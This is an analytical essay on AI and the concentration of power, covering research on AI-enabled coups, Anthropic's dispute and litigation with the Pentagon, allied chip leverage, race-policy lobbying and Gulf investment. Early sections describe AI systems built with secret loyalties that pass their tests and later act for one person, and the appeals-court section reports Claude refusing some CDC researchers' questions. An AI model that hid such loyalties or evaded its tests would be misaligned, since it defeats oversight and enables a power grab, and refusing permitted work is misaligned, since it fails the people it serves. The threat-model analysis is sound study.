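Voters in the leading democracy, unlike people abroad, could remove a government that misused its AI, but only while that government still held fair elections and obeyed the courts. Leaders who want to break those rules have always needed other people's help. When hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government in August 1991, their coup collapsed within three days, partly because commanders held back from storming the Russian parliament. Democracies rely on the same reluctance. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, officials to cancel an election, and analysts to compile a list of the government's opponents. The analysts can also tell a journalist about the list.

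AI could weaken this protection even if nobody plans a coup. An agency that replaces analysts with AI to save money also loses the people who might have objected to an unlawful order. Each replacement may be sensible, and nobody would notice the loss until a leader gave such an order.

### How a small group could take power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, study how a few people, or even one person, could seize power by using AI in place of the people whose cooperation they would otherwise need. They think heads of state, military officials and leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely to try, and that such an attempt could succeed even in an established democracy.

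The summary of the report published by Forethought, a research organisation, describes an AI workforce loyal only to the head of an institution. Human soldiers and officials usually owe loyalty to a constitution or state as well as to their superiors.

Someone could also build a secret loyalty into an AI system during development. The system might pass its tests and do ordinary work for years, then act for that person when an opportunity came. Nobody would have to give a suspicious order beforehand, so a whistleblower would have little to report.

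The remaining danger is that senior people in a government or an AI project could keep exclusive access to AI that surpasses the best human experts in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and cyberattack. They could use it to gain more and more power until they were able to stage a coup.

Wiblin's (2025) interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* covers three routes by which these dangers could lead to a seizure of power. Plotters could turn an existing army against the state, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances. The last route matters most for Amodei's strategy, because the leader of a democracy with a large lead would already lawfully control its best military AI and would only need to stop others from restraining him.

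Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several groups of stakeholders. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI and supervise frontier projects more closely. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so a plotter would have to corrupt more than one.

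Nobody has staged an AI-enabled coup, so the case for these safeguards rests on reasoning about how coups work. Several also depend on people who might want to stage a coup. A president who plans to stay in power illegally will not enforce principles for government use of AI, so legislators or judges must be able to enforce them against him.

### What the "except" rule would forbid

Amodei's rule is that democracies may use AI for defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. In his January essay, he applies it to four uses of AI.

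Amodei considers domestic mass surveillance "entirely illegitimate" and argues that existing American law would not prevent it. The government could probably record every conversation in public places, such as street corners, without violating the constitution. In the past, nobody could have sorted through so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and work out the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens. He would support new civil liberties laws against this, or perhaps a constitutional amendment.

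Amodei rejects domestic mass propaganda just as firmly, but it is harder to distinguish from acceptable persuasion. Every government tries to persuade its citizens, for example to get vaccinated or pay their taxes. An AI that tailored a vaccination message to each person's fears might save lives, but a government could use the same system to build support for the president. He does not say where acceptable persuasion ends. One possible test is whether citizens know that the government is behind the message.

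He is less strict about fully autonomous weapons, because a democracy may need them against an invader. He wants governments to approach them with great caution and not rush to use them. Since a handful of people could command a drone army, he suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to oversee such weapons directly.

He recommends similar care with strategic advice from AI, which may be the hardest of the four uses to supervise. A drone army is visible, but a president could ask an AI how to delay an election or which judges would give in to pressure, and to an outsider this would look like the same ordinary staff work as asking how to deter an invasion.

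The rule alone does not settle these cases. Read literally, it might ban autonomous weapons as soon as China had them, since any democracy that built them would become more like China in that respect. Amodei avoids this result by asking whether a use has a legitimate purpose and whether enough people can stop its abuse. Whether a use is acceptable then depends mostly on those two questions, and answering them requires laws and institutions.

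### The proposals of June 2026

In his June essay, Amodei proposed some of those laws. He wants autonomous weapons, and especially the systems that coordinate them, to answer to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers instead of blindly following commands. This could mean giving a legal panel or the courts an "off switch", training the systems to seek out and obey legitimate authority, or both. His proposed ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home would also cover police work.

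These measures come closest to replacing a soldier who refuses an unlawful order. But an off switch helps only if a judge learns of the order in time and the executive cannot disconnect the switch. If two people both claim to be the lawful commander in a disputed election, a weapon trained to obey legitimate authority would have to choose between them or stop working.

Closing the loophole that lets agencies buy Americans' data in bulk would remove much of the material for mass surveillance, but it would not cover recordings the government makes itself, as in the street-corner example.

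His last proposal is that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses in that action. He suggests basing this right on due process, the constitutional right to a lawyer or the law that governs how federal agencies act. It would help a small business fighting a regulator but do little for someone under secret surveillance, who does not know there is anything to contest.

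None of these proposals deals specifically with propaganda or strategic advice. Amodei's plan for compulsory testing of AI models also doesn't mention secret loyalties. It covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and an AI that secretly but faithfully served a human might pass all four kinds of test.

Congress would have to pass these measures, and the president could veto them. Anthropic had meanwhile tried to put two limits into a contract with the Pentagon, the US defence department, which now uses the name Department of War.

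### What the Pentagon demanded

The best account of the negotiations is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin wrote it when she ruled for Anthropic in August, but she based most of her history on facts neither side disputed.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Despite these limits, the Pentagon gave the company a high-level security clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, during talks about a new military platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most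 of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic had different reasons for objecting to lethal autonomous warfare and mass domestic surveillance. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, an objection that better models could remove. More capable models would strengthen the objection to surveillance. Amodei also argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address, and *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, quotes the company's public position that mass domestic surveillance "constitutes a violation of fundamental rights".

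On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The District Court later pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, because one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

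Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during a six-month transition. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had led the negotiations, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

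### What OpenAI agreed to

Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon. Amodei wrote in a leaked memo to his staff, which the District Court describes, that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's arrangement was "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just benefited from his company's refusal, so his opinion doesn't establish how much protection the layer gives.

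Hegseth had already required an "any lawful use" clause in all AI contracts, which suggests that OpenAI accepted the wording Anthropic had rejected and relied on technical safeguards and existing law to prevent abuse. Technical safeguards could be stronger than Anthropic's limits in one respect, because Anthropic's terms were only a promise by the customer, and the company could neither see how the military used Claude nor enforce the restrictions. But if OpenAI's safeguards allow every lawful use, they would not stop the surveillance that Amodei thinks the law wrongly permits. Legality is also a looser standard than OpenAI's own 2025 definition of democratic AI, which ruled out using AI to control citizens.

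The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity. Harris and Cho report that by 1 May the Pentagon had nonetheless agreed to use AI from eight companies, including Google and Elon Musk's xAI, in its classified systems.

### Why two courts disagreed

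Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, and the company had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

The law in the California case allows the defence secretary to exclude a supplier when an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in late March and gave her full ruling on 27 August. She found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down Claude once the military had installed it, and that the Pentagon tested each new model before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had criticised it in the press.

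Lin concluded that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic". She ruled that this was unlawful retaliation under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and that the government should have given the company a chance to respond before punishing it. She also found that Hegseth had no legal power to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. But she accepted that the Pentagon could buy its AI from whichever company it liked.

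The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit heard the case under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the risk of courts managing the military's access to AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

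The main difference was whether the supplier had to have bad intentions. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the majority did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had none. The majority held that the 2018 law did not require bad intentions, so Hegseth's concern about Claude only had to be reasonable. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that this law required malice too. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech claim, although its concerns about the company's products came partly from the same incidents that Lin had found unconvincing.

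In one of those incidents, Claude refused to answer some questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin had noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The appeals court gave the refusal more weight and, according to Steptoe, accepted the Pentagon's worry that people could die if an AI model refused to cooperate during an operation.

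Commanders have good reason to want weapons that work, and a weapon that can refuse an unlawful order might also refuse a lawful one by mistake. Under this ruling, a defence secretary may treat that possibility as a reason to exclude the weapon's maker. Amodei's proposal for weapons that do not blindly follow orders would therefore need a law requiring such weapons. Without one, the Pentagon can choose suppliers whose systems never refuse, and companies that build in a safeguard meant to replace the soldier's conscience would be at a commercial disadvantage.

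### Where the dispute stands

Under the two rulings, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts but cannot impose the much wider boycott that Hegseth announced. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, warns that federal contractors who rely on Claude still face legal risk and disruption, because the government needed to win only one of the cases.

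On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that on 18 November the government urged them to refuse, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance. The request was still pending two days later. Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation remains in force unless the court overturns it or the Pentagon withdraws it.

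A withdrawal does not look close. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic's terms prevented the Pentagon from using Claude for weapons development and battlefield management. Those restrictions are much broader than the two that Lin found Anthropic had insisted on.

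Other parts of the government have wanted more of Anthropic's technology. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity abilities, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to use it. In June, the Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, then lifted them 18 days later. Amodei favors such controls as a way to hold back China, but a government can evidently apply them to a domestic company too.

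### Did the favoured government reject the limits?

The dispute can be read as evidence against Amodei's strategy, which relies on the coalition's members accepting limits on their own use of AI. Anthropic asked the American government to keep two such limits, which the Pentagon had operated under for more than a year. The government refused and then tried to cut off much of the company's business. A government that rejected these limits from a company whose product it already used seems unlikely to accept stricter ones from allied governments, which would have less influence over it.

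The refusal alone is limited evidence of intended misuse, because Lin's account does not show that the Pentagon planned mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted the right to do anything lawful and objected to a company setting tighter limits. A government could take that position and still obey a law that banned the same uses. Amodei answers that current law leaves too much open, but that is a reason to change the law and doesn't prove that officials intended to exploit it.

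The retaliation is more troubling. The case for trusting democracies with AI depends on people being able to criticise the government without being punished. A federal judge found that senior officials had punished a company largely because it criticised them. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials, who served under presidents of both parties, called the Pentagon's process a "sham". They pointed out that Hegseth announced his decision four days before he formally made it. They also warned that companies would hesitate to build in any safeguard the Pentagon might dislike.

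This is one dispute, and a different president might have handled it differently, but Amodei's strategy cannot depend on who is president. A lasting American lead would pass to every government that voters elected, including ones much less willing to accept limits.

### Or did the checks work?

On the other reading, the dispute shows how a democracy restrains its leaders. Anthropic refused a demand from the world's most powerful military, explained its reasons in public and sued. A judge ruled most of the government's response illegal. Former judges, retired military officers, civil liberties groups and employees of competing companies supported Anthropic in court. The company later had a record stock market debut, and Harris and Cho report a surge in public use of Claude. It is hard to imagine a Chinese AI company defying its country's military this way and prospering.

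This is evidence for the premise that democratic institutions can restrain power. But the restraint protected Anthropic more than it protected the public from misuse of AI. Neither court decided whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous warfare, and neither ruling limits what the Pentagon does with other companies' models. The California ruling took almost six months. The Washington judges were reluctant to interfere during a war, so a leader who wanted to misuse AI could choose to do it in wartime.

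Anthropic's refusal also had less effect because the Pentagon had other suppliers, which let it replace the only one that objected. Davidson and his co-authors recommend using several suppliers so that no single company can build a secret loyalty into all of a government's AI. But this protects citizens from a dangerous government only if all the suppliers have to refuse the same things.

### Whether a company should set limits for an elected government

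The government's supporters say Anthropic is the one concentrating power, since voters did not elect Amodei and cannot remove him. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. According to Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, the Trump-aligned institute later cited Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI when it urged the D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case.

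Amodei accepts much of the principle. He wrote in February that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and in June that AI could not safely be entrusted to companies alone. He argues that Anthropic only declined to sell its product for two purposes, which it announced in advance. He said it never tried to block a particular operation and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Companies often refuse sales, and a drone maker's refusal to build armed drones would not normally be called a veto.

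One episode fits this defence less well. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. Lin found no evidence that the company wanted any role in operations beyond its usage terms. Still, an official who had to call a company for permission during an attack would reasonably feel that the company had some control over the operation.

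The charge also becomes more serious as the number of suppliers falls. Eight other companies were willing to provide AI, so Anthropic's refusal inconvenienced the Pentagon but did not determine how the country fights. If one company had AI far better than everyone else's, its refusal would be hardest to justify democratically, because it could determine whether the country was able to defend itself. But that is also the only situation in which a single company's refusal could prevent a government from misusing the best AI.

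Legislation would avoid this problem. If Congress banned mass surveillance with AI and set rules for autonomous weapons, every supplier would face the same limits, set by elected representatives, and the Pentagon could not escape them by switching suppliers. Hegseth's demand that suppliers allow all lawful uses would then be much less alarming, because the uses Anthropic refused would no longer be lawful.

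## Who would hold power inside the coalition

Laws passed by Congress would bind American companies and agencies, but most citizens of Amodei's coalition would live in other countries and could not vote for Congress. Anthropic's May 2026 paper describes a favourable scenario in which a small number of companies lead in AI by 2028, and adds, "All are based in the US." For the Netherlands or Japan, every frontier AI system would then be subject to another country's courts and president.

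### What the allies would control

The allies would still control much of the supply chain for AI chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. According to Anthropic, China cannot make enough good chips to compete without these machines. South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Nvidia designs 80 to 95 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to American Affairs, but TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, 110 miles from the Chinese mainland.

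Few frontier models come from these countries. Google DeepMind is based in London, but an American company owns it. Allied governments would therefore have leverage over several steps in making AI but very little over the finished product.

Each side could hurt the other by withholding what it supplies, but an American cutoff would take effect sooner. If the Dutch government stopped ASML's deliveries, existing chip factories and datacenters would keep running, and the first companies to suffer would be ASML and its customer TSMC. An American company that provides its model over the internet can cut off a foreign customer within minutes, and the US government can order it to do so, as the reported export controls on two of Anthropic's models in June suggest. Stopping ASML's deliveries would still matter, because AI companies have made huge spending commitments that assume a growing supply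 of chips. But it would give an ally little leverage in a crisis that lasted a few weeks.

Washington also has some power over its allies' exports. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the American chip controls of October 2022 as "sweeping, unilateral, extraterritorial". The controls applied to foreign companies whose products relied on American technology, so the United States could make the most important decision of Amodei's future coalition without the other members' consent.

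The United States is reducing its dependence on Taiwan. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a collection of data on how governments and companies react to policies, records that the CHIPS Act set aside $52.7 billion for the American chip industry. TSMC accepted a $6.6 billion grant and $5 billion in loans for factories in Arizona, which have since produced the first American-made wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Making chips at home protects the United States if China blockades Taiwan, but it also gives Taiwan less to bargain with. The European Union passed its own chips act within thirteen months of the American one, and Japan and South Korea put money into their domestic industries. *GPS-Bench* classes these as defensive subsidies in response to the American program, so the allies were protecting themselves from one another as well as from China.

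Early access to a model can be another source of power. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have had first access to it. The same reasoning applies among allies, in a milder form. Anthropic had good reasons to limit the release, but any allied government that was not selected had to wait for an American company to give it access.

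How freely the United States shares its AI systems would depend on its goal in the race. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* explains that a country preparing for a war fought with AI has reason to keep its best systems from third countries too, since those countries may leak chips or be easier to spy on. A country that wants economic supremacy has more reason to sell. Allies cannot be sure which policy the next US president will choose.

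*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. This is sensible advice for a country that cannot afford to train frontier models, but it depends on continued access to models trained by others. The Austrian institute oiip thinks open models offer some protection, because they have repeatedly come within months of the frontier and give smaller states AI that is good enough for most purposes.

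Anthropic's policies would weaken that protection. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and Anthropic wants to push Chinese developers 12 to 24 months behind by denying them chips and stopping distillation. If it succeeded, the free alternative available to Kenya or Portugal would fall behind as well. An ally that helps enforce these policies makes itself more dependent on American goodwill, so it could reasonably ask for something in return, such as a vote on how the coalition uses its AI, or permission to run copies of the models in its own datacenters so that nobody in Washington could switch them off. Amodei's September remark about joint governance suggests an arrangement of this kind but doesn't specify the terms.

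### Who gains from race policies

American companies do not all want the same policies, although most of them cite China in arguing for what they want. Export controls help companies that buy advanced chips and hurt those that sell them. At an event in September 2025, Amodei said that selling such chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Lisa Su, who runs the chip designer AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips should remain under export controls but also saw an opportunity to spread American technology around the world. Nvidia has called the controls "misguided".

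The American government has also acquired a financial interest in chip sales to China. The Trump administration planned to let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips there in exchange for 15 per cent of the revenue. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes the anger of Washington's national security experts when the administration allowed Nvidia to resume sales of one such chip, the H20. Earning money from each sale gives the government a reason to loosen the controls, regardless of its stated position on the AI race.

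The controls benefit Anthropic by holding back Chinese competitors and leaving more chips for everyone else, so its support for them is weak evidence of its sincerity. Refusing Chinese customers is better evidence, because the company loses sales. Amodei said in February 2026 that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars of revenue by cutting off companies linked to the CCP. That was a large sum for a company that took in $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, though it would be small now. But the refusal also served Anthropic's interests, since it closed accounts that competitors could have used to copy Claude.

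Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal, and wants American AI companies to get help sharing information about them. Companies with models worth copying would benefit most. A broadly worded ban might also stop a start-up in Seoul or Paris from training a model on Claude's answers.

Public support for infrastructure goes first to whoever owns the factories and datacenters. Nvidia, which owns no chip factories, received no direct credit under the CHIPS Act but gained a second place to have its chips made. People who live near the new datacenters bear some of the burden. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57 per cent of Americans opposed a datacenter in their community and 77 per cent worried that datacenters would raise electricity costs.

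Defence contracts have rewarded some of the loudest advocates of the race. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Over the same period, according to Transformer, the data companies Palantir and Scale AI pressed for more military spending on AI to counter China, and both won large contracts, with Palantir's worth up to $10 billion. Anthropic also sought military work, but lost it by keeping two limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude. That refusal cost it money, but Anthropic was hardly following the race argument at a loss, because someone who cared only about winning the race would have dropped the limits.

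Promoting American AI abroad helps nearly all these companies. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Nvidia would sell the chips, OpenAI would help build the datacenters, and Anthropic would sell Claude to foreign businesses. Anthropic's paper recommends "locking in" trusted American infrastructure to deny China a foothold. That would also make it hard for a country to switch to a French or Japanese supplier.

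None of this refutes the case for a democratic lead in AI. People should get a good vaccine even though its maker profits. But an official who is told that a policy is needed to beat China should ask for separate evidence that it would do so.

### A study of how companies used the race

The Transformer article that traced the race story back to 2017 draws on a longer study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Liu, a journalist, wrote the article, which described the study as forthcoming, and Hashim edits Transformer. In October, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cited the study as an unpublished paper titled *When the Chips Are Down*, dated 28 April 2026, and listed no journal for it. So the full study has come out as a working paper.

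According to the article, the study traces how technology companies used the AI race to promote a wide range of policies. The evidence includes newspaper advertisements, industry papers, congressional testimony and lobbying campaigns, which Liu presents alongside the contracts and government appointments that followed. She also quotes specialists on China. This kind of history can show who made an argument, when, and what they stood to gain, but it is much weaker evidence that officials would have decided differently without it.

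The idea of an AI race has been used to argue for opposite policies. Under President Biden, a network that included the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, the research institute RAND and Amodei argued for restricting China's access to chips, partly because they thought artificial general intelligence might arrive soon and give its first owner lasting dominance. Under Trump, investors and companies close to the White House used the race to argue for selling American technology widely and regulating it less. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and so did Altman personally.

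OpenAI had used the argument long before that. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Liu cites, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in every proposal.

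Companies have also cited the race to oppose safety rules. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that major AI companies, including Google, adopted the language of national security in their advice to the White House. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, concludes that tying AI to American values such as business, innovation and democracy made it harder to criticise.

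Liu also doubts that China is in the race American companies describe. China's main national plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the government has not gathered the country's compute into one project, as a serious state effort to build AGI would require. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the real race to AGI is between mostly American companies. But the heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, say they are pursuing AGI too, and the government could change its plans in less time than it takes to build a factory.

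The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation that has close links with Anthropic and also funded RAND. Liu seems unlikely to be biased towards her funder, since she names it as one of the influences on Biden's policy.

The study does not show that the fear of China is false or that everyone who voices it is insincere. But Nvidia and Anthropic cannot both be right about chip sales, because they take conflicting positions and each says its own is the way to stay ahead.

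### The Gulf monarchies

The word "democratic" can be stretched to include the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar, rich American partners whose citizens cannot vote their rulers out of office. In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt group of datacenters in Abu Dhabi and the first partnership in its OpenAI for Countries programme. The Emirati company G42, whose chairman is the country's national security adviser, would build the datacenters, and OpenAI would run them with the American software company Oracle.

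OpenAI said it was helping the UAE's government build its own AI capacity in coordination with Washington, and that the UAE would invest in American datacenters in return. Altman added that the project would let breakthroughs in areas such as medicine come from more places. Sacks defended exports of advanced chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia by citing the need "to win the AI race", according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*.

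The project is democratic because an American company supplies the AI, and perhaps because many people in the UAE can use it, but it gives them no more control over their government. OpenAI's own definition of democratic AI rules out governments using AI to amass power, so the test should be what happens if the Emirati authorities want to use the datacenters to watch their citizens. An American operator might refuse, but the datacenters are in the UAE, and the government could seize them, as Amodei warns in his January essay.

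Amodei has faced a similar choice about money. In July 2025 Wired published parts of a message in which he told his staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich "dictators" and that he was not happy about it. But he thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. He wrote that it was difficult to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. Two months later Qatar's sovereign wealth fund took part in a $13 billion investment in Anthropic.

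Amodei distinguished between taking a government's money and giving it the means to build AI. He still opposed large training datacenters in the Gulf, since an authoritarian government could use them to gain military power or pressure democracies. An investor with a small stake and no say in the company has much less ability to do either.

That difference makes Anthropic's choice easier to defend than OpenAI's. But a company that hopes for more money later may not want to offend the investors who have it, and Amodei acknowledged in the message that investors could gain this kind of soft power. He accepted the risk because competitors were already raising money in the Gulf. Each American company can then say that refusing alone would achieve nothing, and an autocracy ends up owning part of the companies that are supposed to keep democracies ahead. The American government could prevent this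 by setting one rule for all of them, but under Trump it has encouraged the Gulf deals.

### Executives deciding for the public

A few executives made these decisions about who should share in a technology that its makers expect to transform the world. Amodei has said that he dislikes this arrangement and that a small group of AI leaders, himself included, should not be in charge of the technology's future (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*).

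In September 2026 Karpf argued that Amodei was nevertheless trying to decide the rules. Amodei had proposed outside evaluators inside every frontier company, common commitments among companies in democracies, and coordination with China. Karpf thinks that all of these could be good ideas in the abstract, but that each would benefit Anthropic and the company could revise any that got in its way. He believes Amodei's concern is sincere, but notes that it was not strong enough to make the company delay its stock market listing.

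Karpf raises the most detailed objection to the evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors inside some banks, but banks accept supervisors because the law requires it and the government can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects that an evaluator with the same skills who earned a fifth as much would eventually apply for one. He compares the arrangement to the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop one of the largest accounting frauds in American history.

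This is a good argument for evaluators whom the government appoints and pays, but it does not support Karpf's broader claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Three months earlier, Amodei had proposed letting the government block models it considers too dangerous. The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God* reports that proposal and makes a different complaint, that he was setting out how he wanted the government to regulate his own company. Amodei replied to critics in August that Anthropic had supported policies that slow down frontier companies and favour their smaller rivals, according to Fortune (2026). Legislators can check that claim against the text of each bill, and they should not rely on Anthropic to do it.

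The argument turned to public consent on November 25, when Axios reported that some people inside Anthropic thought humanity should eventually hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he held this view, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", according to Castro. He compared rule by AI to autocracy and said that even if it were more efficient, that would not justify giving up self-determination. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control for commercial and political reasons while building the same kind of products as everyone else.

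Lovely answered him directly. He thinks no public, American or otherwise, would vote to build a technology designed to replace its labour, or would allow recursive self-improvement if a referendum or citizens' assembly could decide. He argues that AI companies ask people how they would adjust the technology but never whether it should exist. His example is an exercise in which Anthropic and a non-profit asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles on which Anthropic trains Claude. Anthropic alone decided what to do with their answers. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February that representative governments might one day contribute to those principles, but that he wouldn't do it yet because legislatures are too slow.

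In his post, Amodei describes how a society should govern AI once companies have built it, whereas Lovely wants society to decide first whether they may build it. Congress could ban the development of superintelligence if enough of its members wanted to, but it is hard to take its inaction as consent while AI companies spend heavily to influence it.

Under Lovely's proposal, a referendum in the United States would give Americans the choice he wants them to have, but Dutch, Japanese and Kenyan citizens would be subject to the result without having a vote. If the decision is as important as both men think, a vote in one country is not enough to make it democratic.

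### One Western project or several

Governments could gain more control by merging the leading companies into a single project. Rendall and colleagues recount that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. That December, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively opposed a single project in their Forethought essay *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, mainly because it would concentrate power.

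A merger would end the commercial race between the companies inside it. OpenAI would no longer have to release a model early because Anthropic was about to release one. But Hadshar and Davidson point out that China might see a large American government project as a threat and speed up its own work, so the overall effect on racing is uncertain.

They are also unsure about security. A single project would have fewer points of entry to guard and could get more help from the government. It would also be a more valuable target, and might attract serious attacks sooner. A simple calculation, which is not theirs, shows the trade-off. Suppose five companies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of losing their best model to a spy. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. A merged project would be safer as long as its risk stayed below 41 per cent.

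A merger can make AI easier to abuse even as it makes it harder to steal. A thief needs only one company to fail, but someone who wants to control all the best AI needs every company to fail. If, to use invented numbers, each of the five had a 10 per cent chance of falling under one person's secret control, and these chances were again independent, all five would do so only once in 100,000 cases. With a single project, the figure would be one in ten.

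That comparison is weakest in assuming that the companies are independent. All the leading American companies obey the same president and want the same government contracts, and when the Pentagon demanded AI for any lawful use, eight other companies were willing to supply it. Rivals also check one another only while none is far ahead. If recursive self-improvement put one company a year ahead, the others could do little to restrain it, and the public would face the dangers of a single project without even the formal oversight that a government might impose on one.

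Lawfare gives one reason to expect rival companies to stay close. Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI, a much smaller company, then used it to take the lead. Such competition limits the power of any one company, but it depends on ideas spreading, which a secret national project would try to prevent.

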